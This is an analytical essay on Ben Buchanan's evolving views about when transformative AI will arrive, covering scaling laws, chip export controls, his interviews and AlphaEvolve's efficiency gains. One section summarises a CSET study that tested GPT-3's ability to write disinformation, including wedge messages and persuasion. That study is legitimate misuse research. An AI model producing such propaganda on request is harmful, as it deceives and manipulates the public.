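# Ben Buchanan on how soon transformative AI will arrive

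## What Buchanan wrote about AI progress before and during his first year in government

Ben Buchanan is an American scholar of cybersecurity and artificial intelligence who worked in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2025. He earned a doctorate in war studies at King's College London, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and then taught at Georgetown University, where he directed the CyberAI Project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. His first two books, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* and *The Hacker and the State*, are about hacking between states. His White House posts included Director for Technology and National Security on the National Security Council and Special Advisor for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. As special advisor, he coordinated the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein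 Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He now teaches at Johns Hopkins University. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he disclosed that he also advises Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other AI and cybersecurity firms.

In March 2025, soon after Buchanan left office, the New York Times published an interview with him headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites it as a sign of the mood in Washington. Whether the view in the headline was new for Buchanan depends on what he had published earlier and on the distinctions between a few terms that people often confuse.

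A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI could do almost any cognitive task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. Transformative AI could change the economy and state power on the scale of the industrial revolution, even if it didn't match people at everything. Someone could expect transformative AI soon and have no opinion about AGI. For example, a system that could only write software and break into computer networks might shift the balance of power between states. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow.

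### Data first

In 2017 Buchanan and Taylor Miller, a medical student, wrote *Machine Learning for Policymakers*, a primer on AI for people in government. They explain how programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They write admiringly about AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's top players of the board game Go, and about another DeepMind system that made the cooling of Google's data centres 40 percent more efficient. They also complain that people keep raising the standard for what counts as AI, so that it always seems to be still in the future, however much it has already done.

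Buchanan and Miller expected fairly modest progress. They borrow a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's AI group Google Brain, that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, engineers can probably automate it now or in the near future. The rule doesn't cover tasks that take longer, such as writing a decent paragraph. Buchanan and Miller add that machines improve much faster at some tasks than at others, even when people regard both as equally part of intelligence, that they learn badly from small amounts of data, and that they sometimes struggle to apply an idea from one setting in another. For the point about uneven progress, they cite *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that asked AI researchers for their timelines. So Buchanan knew of this kind of forecasting in 2017, but he and Miller didn't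 discuss the survey's dates.

Buchanan and Miller give data the most weight. They rely on a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who found that the amount of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of method did, and two of their seven recommendations ask governments to share or publish more data. They mention computing power in passing, as something that people outside government had only recently been able to get. The paper has no section on general AI. It does include a forecast with a date, in a story about Sam, a 42-year-old truck driver who worries about his job. The forecast is that fully autonomous vehicles are "five to ten years away", which Buchanan and Miller report as other people's projection.

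### The triad, and why compute moved to the top

In *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 CSET paper he wrote alone, Buchanan sums up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Data, algorithms and computing power make up the triad. He credits computer scientists with this division and offers it to policymakers as a way of thinking about the technology.

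Buchanan's example is GPT-3, a text generator that the research laboratory OpenAI unveiled in 2020. For data, OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. The algorithm adjusted some 175 billion parameters, the numerical settings of a neural network, until the network became good at predicting the next word. The computing took days on high-performance machines, at quadrillions of calculations. Readers mistook one sample of the output for human writing 88 percent of the time. Buchanan saw "no signs of diminishing" in the run of breakthroughs. In the same introduction, he warned that officials who did not understand AI would miss what it "cannot yet do, despite its hype", and he listed opacity and hidden bias as existing flaws.

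That summer, Buchanan argued for the importance of compute in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a Foreign Affairs article that Al Majalla has reprinted in full. He complains that policymakers treated processors as a dull commodity while talking endlessly about data, "the new oil" of many speeches. According to OpenAI, the compute behind the leading AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If phone batteries had improved as much, Buchanan writes, one that lasted a day in 2012 would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018. He attributes the growth to faster chips, better ways of making many chips work on one training run, and chips tailored to machine learning. He writes that GPT-3's data and algorithm got the attention, but both would have been useless without the compute.

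That argument rests on two claims. The first is that more compute makes better AI, and the second is that chips gave Washington more leverage over China than data or algorithms did. China had plenty of data and was doing well in algorithms, but it imported 84 percent of its chips, and three countries (Japan, the Netherlands and the United States) controlled over 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. The claim about leverage doesn't depend on a timeline, since it would more or less hold if AI stayed useful at its 2020 level for decades. It leads to the article's main policy idea, limits on what China could buy, which Buchanan later helped to put into effect as the chip export controls.

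Buchanan notes that new chip factories cost upward of $20 billion and that the price of building one doubles every four years. He sees this as an American advantage, since few countries can keep up, but the same facts could have led him to expect slower AI progress. A different CSET report treats cost as a limit on progress. Its abstract calls the growth from 2012 to 2018, when the compute in record-breaking models doubled every 3.4 months, unsustainable and concludes that the next decade of AI could not rely on compute alone. Buchanan does not discuss that possibility in his article. When he writes of a window that is "likely closing", he means the time left to restrict exports, and the only future year he mentions is 2030, China's target for making most of its own chips. He does not mention AGI or predict when AI will reach any particular capability.

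### What the scaling law predicts

A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had put the idea that more compute makes better AI into an equation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. At OpenAI, they trained many language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, calculated as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, while a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 percent.

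Where a developer divides the compute sensibly and has enough data, the loss follows a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C$ is the compute and $C_c$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. To see what ten times the compute buys, divide the new loss by the old one. The constant cancels:

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.050} \approx 0.891$$

So the loss falls by about 11 percent. A model with a loss of 2.00 would drop to 1.78, and its typical probability for the right token would rise from 13.5 to about 17 percent. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or roughly a million, times as much compute. If the 300,000-fold growth that Buchanan cited had all gone into one family of language models, it would have cut the loss by only 47 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar diminishing returns for the other inputs, with each doubling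 of model size or data lowering the loss by a few percent.

The regularity of the results impressed people in 2020. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude, and the details of a model's design hardly mattered. The researchers also calculated that, with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times bigger and use only twice as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data", they write, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson Buchanan and Miller had drawn from Banko and Brill.

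None of this gives a date for AGI, because the formula doesn't include time and no point on the loss scale marks AGI. A forecaster must first predict how much compute developers will have in a given year, which depends on money, chips and electricity. If compute grew tenfold every year, the loss would fall by 11 percent a year, but the forecaster would still need to know what a model with that loss could do. Kaplan and colleagues say that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss brings better performance on useful language tasks. They add that smooth improvement may hide sudden changes in ability, much as an economy's steady growth figure doesn't show which inventions lie behind it.

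"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also warned that the trend would eventually end. Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero. The paper's equations for compute and for data also contradict each other once training reaches about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. The researchers expected the law to fail at or before that point, though they thought the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3, Buchanan's best example of the power of compute, took 3,640 of these units by the number he gives in Foreign Affairs, so it was already near the point where they thought the law might fail. A careful reader in 2020 could have expected either several more years of steady gains or a plateau fairly soon.

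### Testing GPT-3 as a propagandist

Buchanan and several CSET colleagues next tested whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. OpenAI gave them free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public. CSET published their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, in May 2021, the year Buchanan entered government. It describes six tasks that real disinformation campaigns involve. For most of them, the researchers used what they call a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt and picks the best results.

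| Task | What GPT-3 had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy narratives in the manner of QAnon | Easy mimicry; effect on believers unknown |
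| Wedging | Messages aimed at members of racial or religious groups | Credible within minutes, with a human's help |
| Persuasion | Arguments to change minds on Afghanistan and China | Survey respondents shifted their positions |

In the persuasion test, respondents read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people, and the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. That is a large relative change, but it could mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 30 to 60, which would be very different findings. Because people selected the messages, the survey measured what a person could do with GPT-3, and unselected messages might well have been less persuasive.

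The extra training in the table took little data and time. Andrew Lohn, a co-author, says in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) that a small dataset and half an hour of training were enough to make the model write like the New York Times.

The report described GPT-3 as "both powerful and limited": it lost track of a story, drifted towards extreme opinions and could not go beyond its training data. These faults mattered little for disinformation. Vice quotes the researchers' observation that QAnon's vague and sometimes nonsensical messages suited a model that had trouble staying consistent, and that a tendency to make false statements is a small drawback when the aim is to deceive. Still, they did not think GPT-3 could run an operation. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI*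 (2021), the study found that no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election.

Buchanan and his co-authors called their results a low-end estimate of what systems like GPT-3 could offer, because a hostile government would have more money and fewer scruples than they did. That comparison is about users with better resources and doesn't predict when better models will arrive. CSET's summary of the study gives no dates and doesn't mention general AI.

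### The New Fire

Buchanan wrote *The New Fire* (Buchanan and Imbrie, 2022) with Andrew Imbrie, a colleague at CSET. The book came out in March 2022, when both men held government posts, but it belongs with the earlier work because they had finished it before they took those jobs, according to the publisher's note in Abbey's *The New Fire*. Its opening chapters cover the triad of data, algorithms and compute, and the fourth chapter is called "Failure".

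The book's title corrects a comparison Buchanan had used before. In 2017 he and Miller quoted, with approval, Ng's line that AI is "the new electricity", but by the time of the book he and Imbrie rejected it. IET EngX's *Book review* explains that they objected because people have had a couple of centuries to make electricity safe and dependable, and AI is nowhere near that state. Fire both warms and burns, and it also spreads, which is the closest the book comes to a claim about pace. Frank Diana's *The New Fire* (2022) includes a passage on whether any other force could be so productive and so perilous, and "so essentially defined by the exponential growth of its core components".

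The exponential growth described there is in AI's components. Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute can lower the loss by only a tenth, so exponential growth in the components is compatible with either rapid or slow gains in what AI can do.

Buchanan and Imbrie wrote at length about AI's failures. In a July 2022 article, quoted at length in Mind Matters' *If AI Is Like Fire, Let's Not Get Left With Its Ashes* (2022), they describe a system for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, because one hospital had sicker patients. Another system, for detecting skin cancer, had learned to look for a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Staff caught both errors before the systems were used on patients, but Buchanan and Imbrie wonder how many others have gone unnoticed. The failures of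 these single-purpose systems reveal a good deal about how far AI could be trusted in 2022, but very little about how capable it would be in 2030.

The book sorts people into evangelists, who want AI to benefit everyone, warriors, who see a contest between states, and Cassandras, who fear AI. None of these groups is defined by a view on timelines. Ringquist (2024), reviewing the book for a US military journal, highlights a statement that Buchanan and Imbrie repeat, that technology "is not deterministic", because human choices shape it. Someone who holds this view can still make forecasts but has a reason to be wary of them. Ringquist discusses the book's themes in some detail and reports no prediction of AGI.

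### When he became convinced

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that he began looking into AI around 2014 or 2015 because he found it intriguing, and he did not claim to have known where it was going. He placed the turning point "somewhere in the 2018-2020 period when the scaling laws crystallized". He said the strongest technical signal was the 2020 scaling paper, which he credits to Dario Amodei and the team that later founded Anthropic. (Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research; Amodei, a co-author, provided guidance.) GPT-3 followed in May and gave him further evidence that large investments in compute would produce more capable models.

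His publications fit this quite well. He put data first in June 2017 and compute first by the summer of 2020, so he did change his mind around the years he names. He also told ChinaTalk that he arrived at the White House in 2021 with three hypotheses he believed but could not prove: that AI would affect cyber operations, shape the competition between America and China, and keep improving as compute grew. By then he had published versions of all three, including a 2020 CSET report on automated hacking.

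Buchanan's recollections match his earlier writing less closely on scaling laws. The Foreign Affairs article never mentions them. In it, he reasons from GPT-3 back to the compute that made it possible, whereas scaling laws can be used to make predictions about models that do not yet exist. In the interview he recalls that "we could project forward to see where it was headed", but his writing from 2020 contains no such projection, only the remark that the breakthroughs showed no sign of letting up. Perhaps, after five years of success, he remembered the projections as clearer than they had been. It is at least as likely that he left the equations out because he was writing for diplomats and officials, who needed a reason to care about chips and would not have been persuaded by the mathematics.

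The Foreign Affairs article, the introduction to *The AI Triad* and CSET's summary of the GPT-3 study give no date for AGI, and the dated forecast in the 2017 primer is about driverless vehicles. Buchanan's list of hypotheses from 2021 does not include AGI. He may have had private expectations about it, but his publications from before he entered government, and his later recollections of his convictions, are about the direction of AI progress and what drives it.

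## What he said in office and after leaving it

After Buchanan became special advisor in June 2023, his job included explaining AI in public. He often talked about how fast the technology was moving, but said very little about where it would end up. In June 2024 he told Tammy Haddad, host of the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, that a year in AI was "like dog years". He said that "the pace of change" was both the most exciting and the scariest thing about AI, and that the president's staff had decided early on that they could not work at the usual speed of government. AGI did not come up, and he did not predict when AI systems would gain any new ability.

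Buchanan told Haddad that a year earlier he would have called it basically impossible to understand what goes on inside a neural network, but that recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI had made him more hopeful than ever. Haddad also asked about people who believe AI will end the world, and named Elon Musk. Buchanan replied that the White House talked to Musk as it talked to any other company, and he didn't say whether he thought the warnings were right. He added that the administration was not trying to make AI look better or worse and wanted the technology to "earn its reputation".

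### The memorandum and the AGI question

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which set out how the government should use AI for national security and keep American development ahead. Buchanan discussed it on 9 December, six weeks before the administration ended, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS published the conversation as *International AI Policy* (2024). His interviewer, Gregory Allen, compared the memorandum to NSC-68, an early Cold War paper on life with nuclear weapons, and credited the AI memorandum's drafters with "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI".

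Buchanan quoted the memorandum instead of taking up the point about AGI. He used its phrase that the country faced not only a paradigm shift to AI but "a paradigm shift within AI". In the older paradigm, supervised learning, a program learns one task from labelled examples. The Defense Department had used it for years, so officials there could truthfully say they already did AI. The newer paradigm was large general-purpose systems, which Buchanan described "without getting into the AGI discussion". A minute later he said such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence".

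This wording let him make his case to people who thought AGI was nonsense. An intelligence agency has good reason to buy a single model that can translate intercepts, write code and summarise reports, whether or not that model will ever match a person at everything. The wording also reveals little about when Buchanan himself expected AGI, since he would have had the same reason to choose it whether he expected AGI in three years or thirty.

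The administration's work on electricity is a better clue to what Buchanan expected. The memorandum assigned his office to study the obstacles to building more computing capacity and the power to run it. By Allen's count, the largest American AI providers planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy infrastructure in 2025. Buchanan told him that the United States had the money, the chips and the data, and that power was what worried him. He is unlikely to have spent his last weeks in office on power supplies for AI if he thought it would level off soon. He seems to have expected demand for compute to keep growing for years, though he could have expected that without expecting AGI.

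He also told Allen that AI was the first revolutionary technology the Defense Department had not funded. When the government paid for nuclear weapons, space flight and the early internet, it worked closely with the inventors, so it understood what they were building. He said many officials did not understand frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) nearly as well. If he was right, the government had to rely heavily on the companies to learn what was coming.

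### Chip controls that did not depend on a forecast

On 7 October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the Biden administration issued export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. It later widened them. Buchanan was one of a small group of officials who pushed for them, and he told ChinaTalk that his own view was "always maximalist".

The official argument for the controls was that China was using American chips to modernise its armed forces, including its work on nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, and that the United States should not sell a rival the means to do that. Allen told the CSIS audience that anyone could check the facts in Chinese procurement records. Buchanan gave Haddad the same explanation in 2024 and added human rights abuses. He later mentioned cryptologic modelling (calculations for making and breaking codes). The chips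 could already be used for all of these purposes in 2022, so the argument did not depend on further progress in AI.

Allen pointed out that the law requires officials to justify such rules but not to list every reason they had in mind. He asked whether Buchanan had been thinking in 2022 about the larger, more general models on the way. Buchanan declined to speak for his colleagues and said the military facts were "kind of all you need". He said that he himself had been sure for some time that frontier AI mattered for national security and that compute mattered for frontier AI. So he did have a further reason for wanting the controls, based on his belief, published in 2020, that more compute makes better models. That reason didn't depend on when AGI would arrive. A year later he told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies".

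The value of the chip controls depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Buchanan says that the best defence of a lead in computing power is that it buys time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". Suppose the controls set China back by five years. If transformative AI arrives in the third year, the United States will probably have it first and can decide what to do with it. If it arrives in the twentieth, China may well have built its own chip industry, and American firms will have lost sales for a much smaller benefit. People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have more reason to support strict controls, though others can support them too.

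The counterargument Buchanan takes most seriously is that the government cannot enforce the rules because the office responsible, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is chronically short of money. This objection is unrelated to AGI. He rejects the conclusion, but he had acknowledged at CSIS that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy. He also wishes the administration had made two technical changes sooner. It changed its measure of chip performance in 2023 and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, in December 2024.

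### Who said what in the Klein interview

Less than two months after leaving the White House, Buchanan appeared on the podcast of Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist. In the description of the episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein writes that Buchanan believes AGI, "or something like AGI", is "right on the horizon". Klein also gives a more specific estimate, that AGI is "arriving in just a couple of years", which he says he heard from people in AI laboratories, researchers and former White House officials. Buchanan was among those who had contacted Klein, so he may have been a source for that estimate, but Klein does not attribute it to him by name.

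The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) also attributes the claim that AGI is imminent to Klein and his sources. A forum post that shares the episode's title, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, quotes an exchange in which Klein, not Buchanan, talks of "a two- to three-year time frame". In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the AI critic Gary Marcus criticized Klein for excessive certainty.

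The clearest report of Buchanan's own view comes from Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who used to work for Klein. Lee wrote in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* on 14 March 2025 that Buchanan thought transformative AI was "likely to arrive before the end of the decade" and was trying to convince journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously. This is a weaker forecast than "AGI in a couple of years", which would mean early 2027, because the end of the decade is nearly three years later and transformative AI is a lower bar than AGI. "Likely" presumably means better than even odds, but Lee's summary has no percentage.

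The Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* gives Buchanan a shorter timeline, reporting that he thought AGI might be only a few years away and would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That may be accurate, but Klein attributes the prediction that AGI will arrive during Trump's term to the people who talk to him, so the writer could have mistaken the group's view for Buchanan's. Lee's version is safer to rely on. The two dates are not far apart, and the larger disagreement is over whether Buchanan was predicting AGI or transformative AI.

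The headline goes further than Buchanan had in office. He had told Allen that many people in government understood frontier AI poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that "the government knows" AGI is coming. The headline makes more sense as a description of a few officials, including Buchanan.

### What he said later, and his work for Anthropic

Klein said he invited Buchanan because Buchanan had been at the centre of AI policy for years and was "not connected to an A.I. lab". By that autumn, Buchanan was advising AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, according to a disclosure in *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025). In the paper, the disclosure comes after Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Buchanan made a similar disclosure to ChinaTalk when he brought up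 an Anthropic report on Chinese hacking, and said he had played no part in the report.

He did not say on either occasion when the work began, so Klein's introduction may have been accurate in March. The connection still matters because a company that sells frontier models gains if officials believe those models will soon be far more important. But Buchanan made his most definite forecast before he disclosed the work, and he became less definite afterwards, which gives little reason to think that Anthropic's money shortened his timeline.

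*The AI Grand Bargain*, which appeared in the November/December 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs, gives no date for AGI. Buchanan and Collins argue that American AI companies have done well with little government help but now need things only the government can provide or make easier, such as electricity, visas for foreign researchers and protection from spies. In return, they say, the companies should help the military and the intelligence agencies use AI. Foreign Affairs raised the same concern when it introduced its podcast interview with Buchanan, saying that American superiority was less secure than many people assumed.

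Buchanan and Collins call AI's progress "breakneck" and warn that officials will have to make decisions under "exceptionally tight timelines". They are more careful about what AI will eventually do, describing the technology as "rapidly progressing along an unpredictable path". They attribute the fear that one person could use AI to create a deadly pathogen to "several top AI thinkers", and they discuss mass automation only as a possibility.

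Buchanan and Collins also argue that progress depends on policy, because the construction of new AI capacity "will stall" without more electricity. In 2020 Buchanan had not asked whether cost might slow AI. Here he and Collins consider a physical limit, though they think the government can remove it. If they are right, forecasts of AI progress for the end of the decade need to take power plants and permits into account.

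In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that one of the most important current questions was "just how good AI is going to get and when", and suggested that students research it. He saw "no signs of AI progress slowing down" and thought it might be accelerating, partly because AlphaEvolve, a Google system, had given early evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Discussing software that finds security flaws, he said people could "debate the timelines and the pace" but that he saw no reason for the improvement to stop. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, called it foolhardy for a country to stake everything on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task. Buchanan replied that he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future" on it, but nor would he advise giving up preeminence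 in AI.

Superintelligence is more prominent in the title of his next book with Collins, *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World* (Buchanan and Collins, 2026), which Penguin Random House scheduled for 10 November 2026. The publisher writes that humanity "may soon create" systems that outperform people at virtually every cognitive task, and that the next few years "may decide the next few decades". Publishers write such summaries to sell books, so the wording is poor evidence of exactly what Buchanan and Collins expect. Even so, the summary gives no year for these systems and hedges both claims with "may".

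The publisher also describes AI progress as "so stunning and yet so predictable", whereas Buchanan and Collins had called its path unpredictable a year earlier. Both could be true, since scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, not which abilities it will have. A person could reasonably be confident that models will keep improving but quite unsure what they will be able to do in 2028.

### Did his forecast change, or only his freedom to state it?

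Of these statements, only the view that Lee reported has a date attached.

| When | Source | What was coming | Date | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Washington AI Network | Rapid change | None | AI must "earn its reputation" |
| December 2024 | CSIS | General-purpose systems | None | Set AGI aside |
| March 2025 | Lee, on Buchanan's view | Transformative AI | Before the end of the decade | "Likely" |
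| November 2025 | Buchanan and Collins, *The AI Grand Bargain* | More powerful AI | None | "Unpredictable path" |
| Late 2025 | ChinaTalk | Continued, perhaps faster, progress | None | Timelines open to debate |
| November 2026 (scheduled) | Publisher's summary of *The Bitter Struggle* | AI better than people at virtually every cognitive task | "Soon" | "May" |

Buchanan may have come to expect transformative AI within the decade while he was in government, at some point between 2021 and 2024. That would fit everything he has said in public. AGI was not among the hypotheses he remembers bringing to the White House in 2021, and AI improved a great deal during the next four years. He also changes his mind when the evidence changes, as he did about understanding neural networks.

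It is less plausible that Buchanan changed his mind after leaving office. He sidestepped AGI at CSIS on 9 December 2024, and Lee's article about Buchanan's efforts to persuade people appeared 95 days later. That left him little time to reach a new conclusion about the future of AI and start campaigning about it. In the exchange quoted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he also told Klein that the administration had been preparing for something that would come only after it left office and that its successors would need to handle. By his own account, he already expected it while he was in the White House. This recollection is flattering, since it makes the administration's policies look farsighted, but it fits what he was doing at the time, particularly the work on electricity.

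His job limited what he could say. He told Haddad that he probably shouldn't comment on criticism of American companies. When she asked which company was best at labelling AI-generated content, he joked that the White House lawyer on his shoulder was telling him to avoid the question. Both remarks were about companies, but giving a date for AGI would have been at least as awkward. Reporters would have treated it as the government's official forecast, and he would have had to explain why the administration wasn't doing more about AGI.

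Buchanan could speak as freely in November 2025 as in March, yet he and Collins again left a timeline out of *The AI Grand Bargain*. They probably didn't need one, because even a reader who thinks AGI is a century away could agree to their proposals for more power plants, more visas and better security. Buchanan had also argued for the chip controls without relying on a timeline. Because he prefers arguments that work on any timeline, his silence about AGI, both in office and afterwards, is weak evidence of what he believes.

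Buchanan most likely believed by the end of 2024 that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, and said so after he left government. It is much harder to tell when he formed this view. He could have done so in 2021 or as late as 2024, and his public statements from those years fit either date.

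## The evidence he cites that progress is fast

In the late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Buchanan gave his fullest reasons for expecting fast progress. He argued that models kept improving as developers used more compute, that AI had begun to improve AI, and that it was getting better at finding flaws in software. Much more evidence has come out since, but only some of it helps predict when transformative AI will arrive.

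### Scaling since 2020

"For the past five years, the scaling laws have held," Buchanan said. The 2020 scaling law is about a model's error in predicting the next word, and he cited no measurements of that error. He probably meant more loosely that developers who spent more on compute kept getting more capable models.

The argument that scaling has stalled starts from the same law, under which each improvement costs far more than the last. The supply of good human writing to train on is also limited. Developers could therefore get less and less for their money even if the law held perfectly. One reader put it more bluntly, writing "Scaling is dead" in a comment on the interview.

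The usual reply is that developers found new uses for compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. The 2020 formula covers neither technique. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

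So Buchanan was right that progress had not slowed and that it might be accelerating. But the cause may not be the one that convinced him in 2020. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, so compute still matters, but nobody could have predicted a speed-up in 2024 from the original formula.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and finds the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that the length now doubles roughly every four months, down from seven. That means eightfold growth in a year instead of a little over threefold.

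The change surprised at least one professional forecaster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January 2026, when the record was about five hours, she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 12 hours. That number is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few tasks that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

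Mythos Preview also shows how much an estimate of the pace depends on where an analyst thinks the trend changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's own scores on an index like Epoch AI's. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, in late 2025, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, 1.9 times as fast. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times as fast. The larger figure relies on two months in which the score rose by about eight points. Mythos Preview may simply have been a bigger model than the ones before it, in which case the pace could fall back.

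Higher scores don't guarantee useful work, either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to its *Our latest work*. The trial covered only one employer, whose work is demanding. But transformative AI has to change the economy, so a trial on real work is more relevant than an index of test scores.

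### What AlphaEvolve found

Buchanan called AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, "the best evidence we've seen thus far of recursive self-improvement". He said people had done matrix multiplication the same way for more than 50 years, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it 23 percent better. Matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third, makes up most of the arithmetic in training a model, so a 23 percent improvement in all of it would be very important.

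Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report nothing of the kind. Buchanan seems to have run two separate results together.

To use AlphaEvolve, an engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions go into a database that supplies examples for Gemini's next attempts. The method works only on problems whose answers a computer can score, so it suits mathematics and software much better than biology.

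The 23 percent speedup was in a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Google's chips multiply large matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for choosing the block size, without changing the underlying mathematics. On average, the kernel ran 23 percent faster with this rule than with the one Google's experts had written.

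Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 percent, which suggests that the kernel was a small part of the job. If "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, and the kernel took up a fraction $f$ of the training time, then

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.05$$

So even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened Gemini's training by only about a twentieth.

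The 50-year-old method belongs to the other result. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the method students learn at school. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Mathematicians already knew of some methods with fewer than 49, but those either worked only in a very restricted number system or could not build up to larger matrices. With AlphaEvolve's method, one can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones, then treat each of those the same way. Each level saves one multiplication in 49, or about 2 percent. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels:

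$$\left(\frac{48}{49}\right)^6 \approx 0.88$$

That is about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method needs. On real chips, the extra additions and data movement can easily take more time than this saves, and Novikov and colleagues do not report using the method to train Gemini. The method is impressive because it beat a 56-year-old record, but it has had little direct effect on how fast AI improves.

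Most of AlphaEvolve's other successes inside Google were also large gains on small parts of a system or small gains on large ones.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Gain | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster | Gemini's training time fell by 1% |
| 4×4 matrix multiplication | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | None reported |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Slightly more compute for every use |
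| FlashAttention, a kernel for a core operation in language models | 32% faster | Cheaper to run one important model |

A 1 percent cut shortens a 100-day training run by a day. Google would need 69 such cuts in a row to halve the training time. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and write that it takes months for an improvement to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The saving in staff time may matter more, because AlphaEvolve took days to do a kind of tuning that had taken engineers several months. Buchanan was right that this was recursive self-improvement, since Gemini helped speed up its own training, but he made it sound much bigger than it was.

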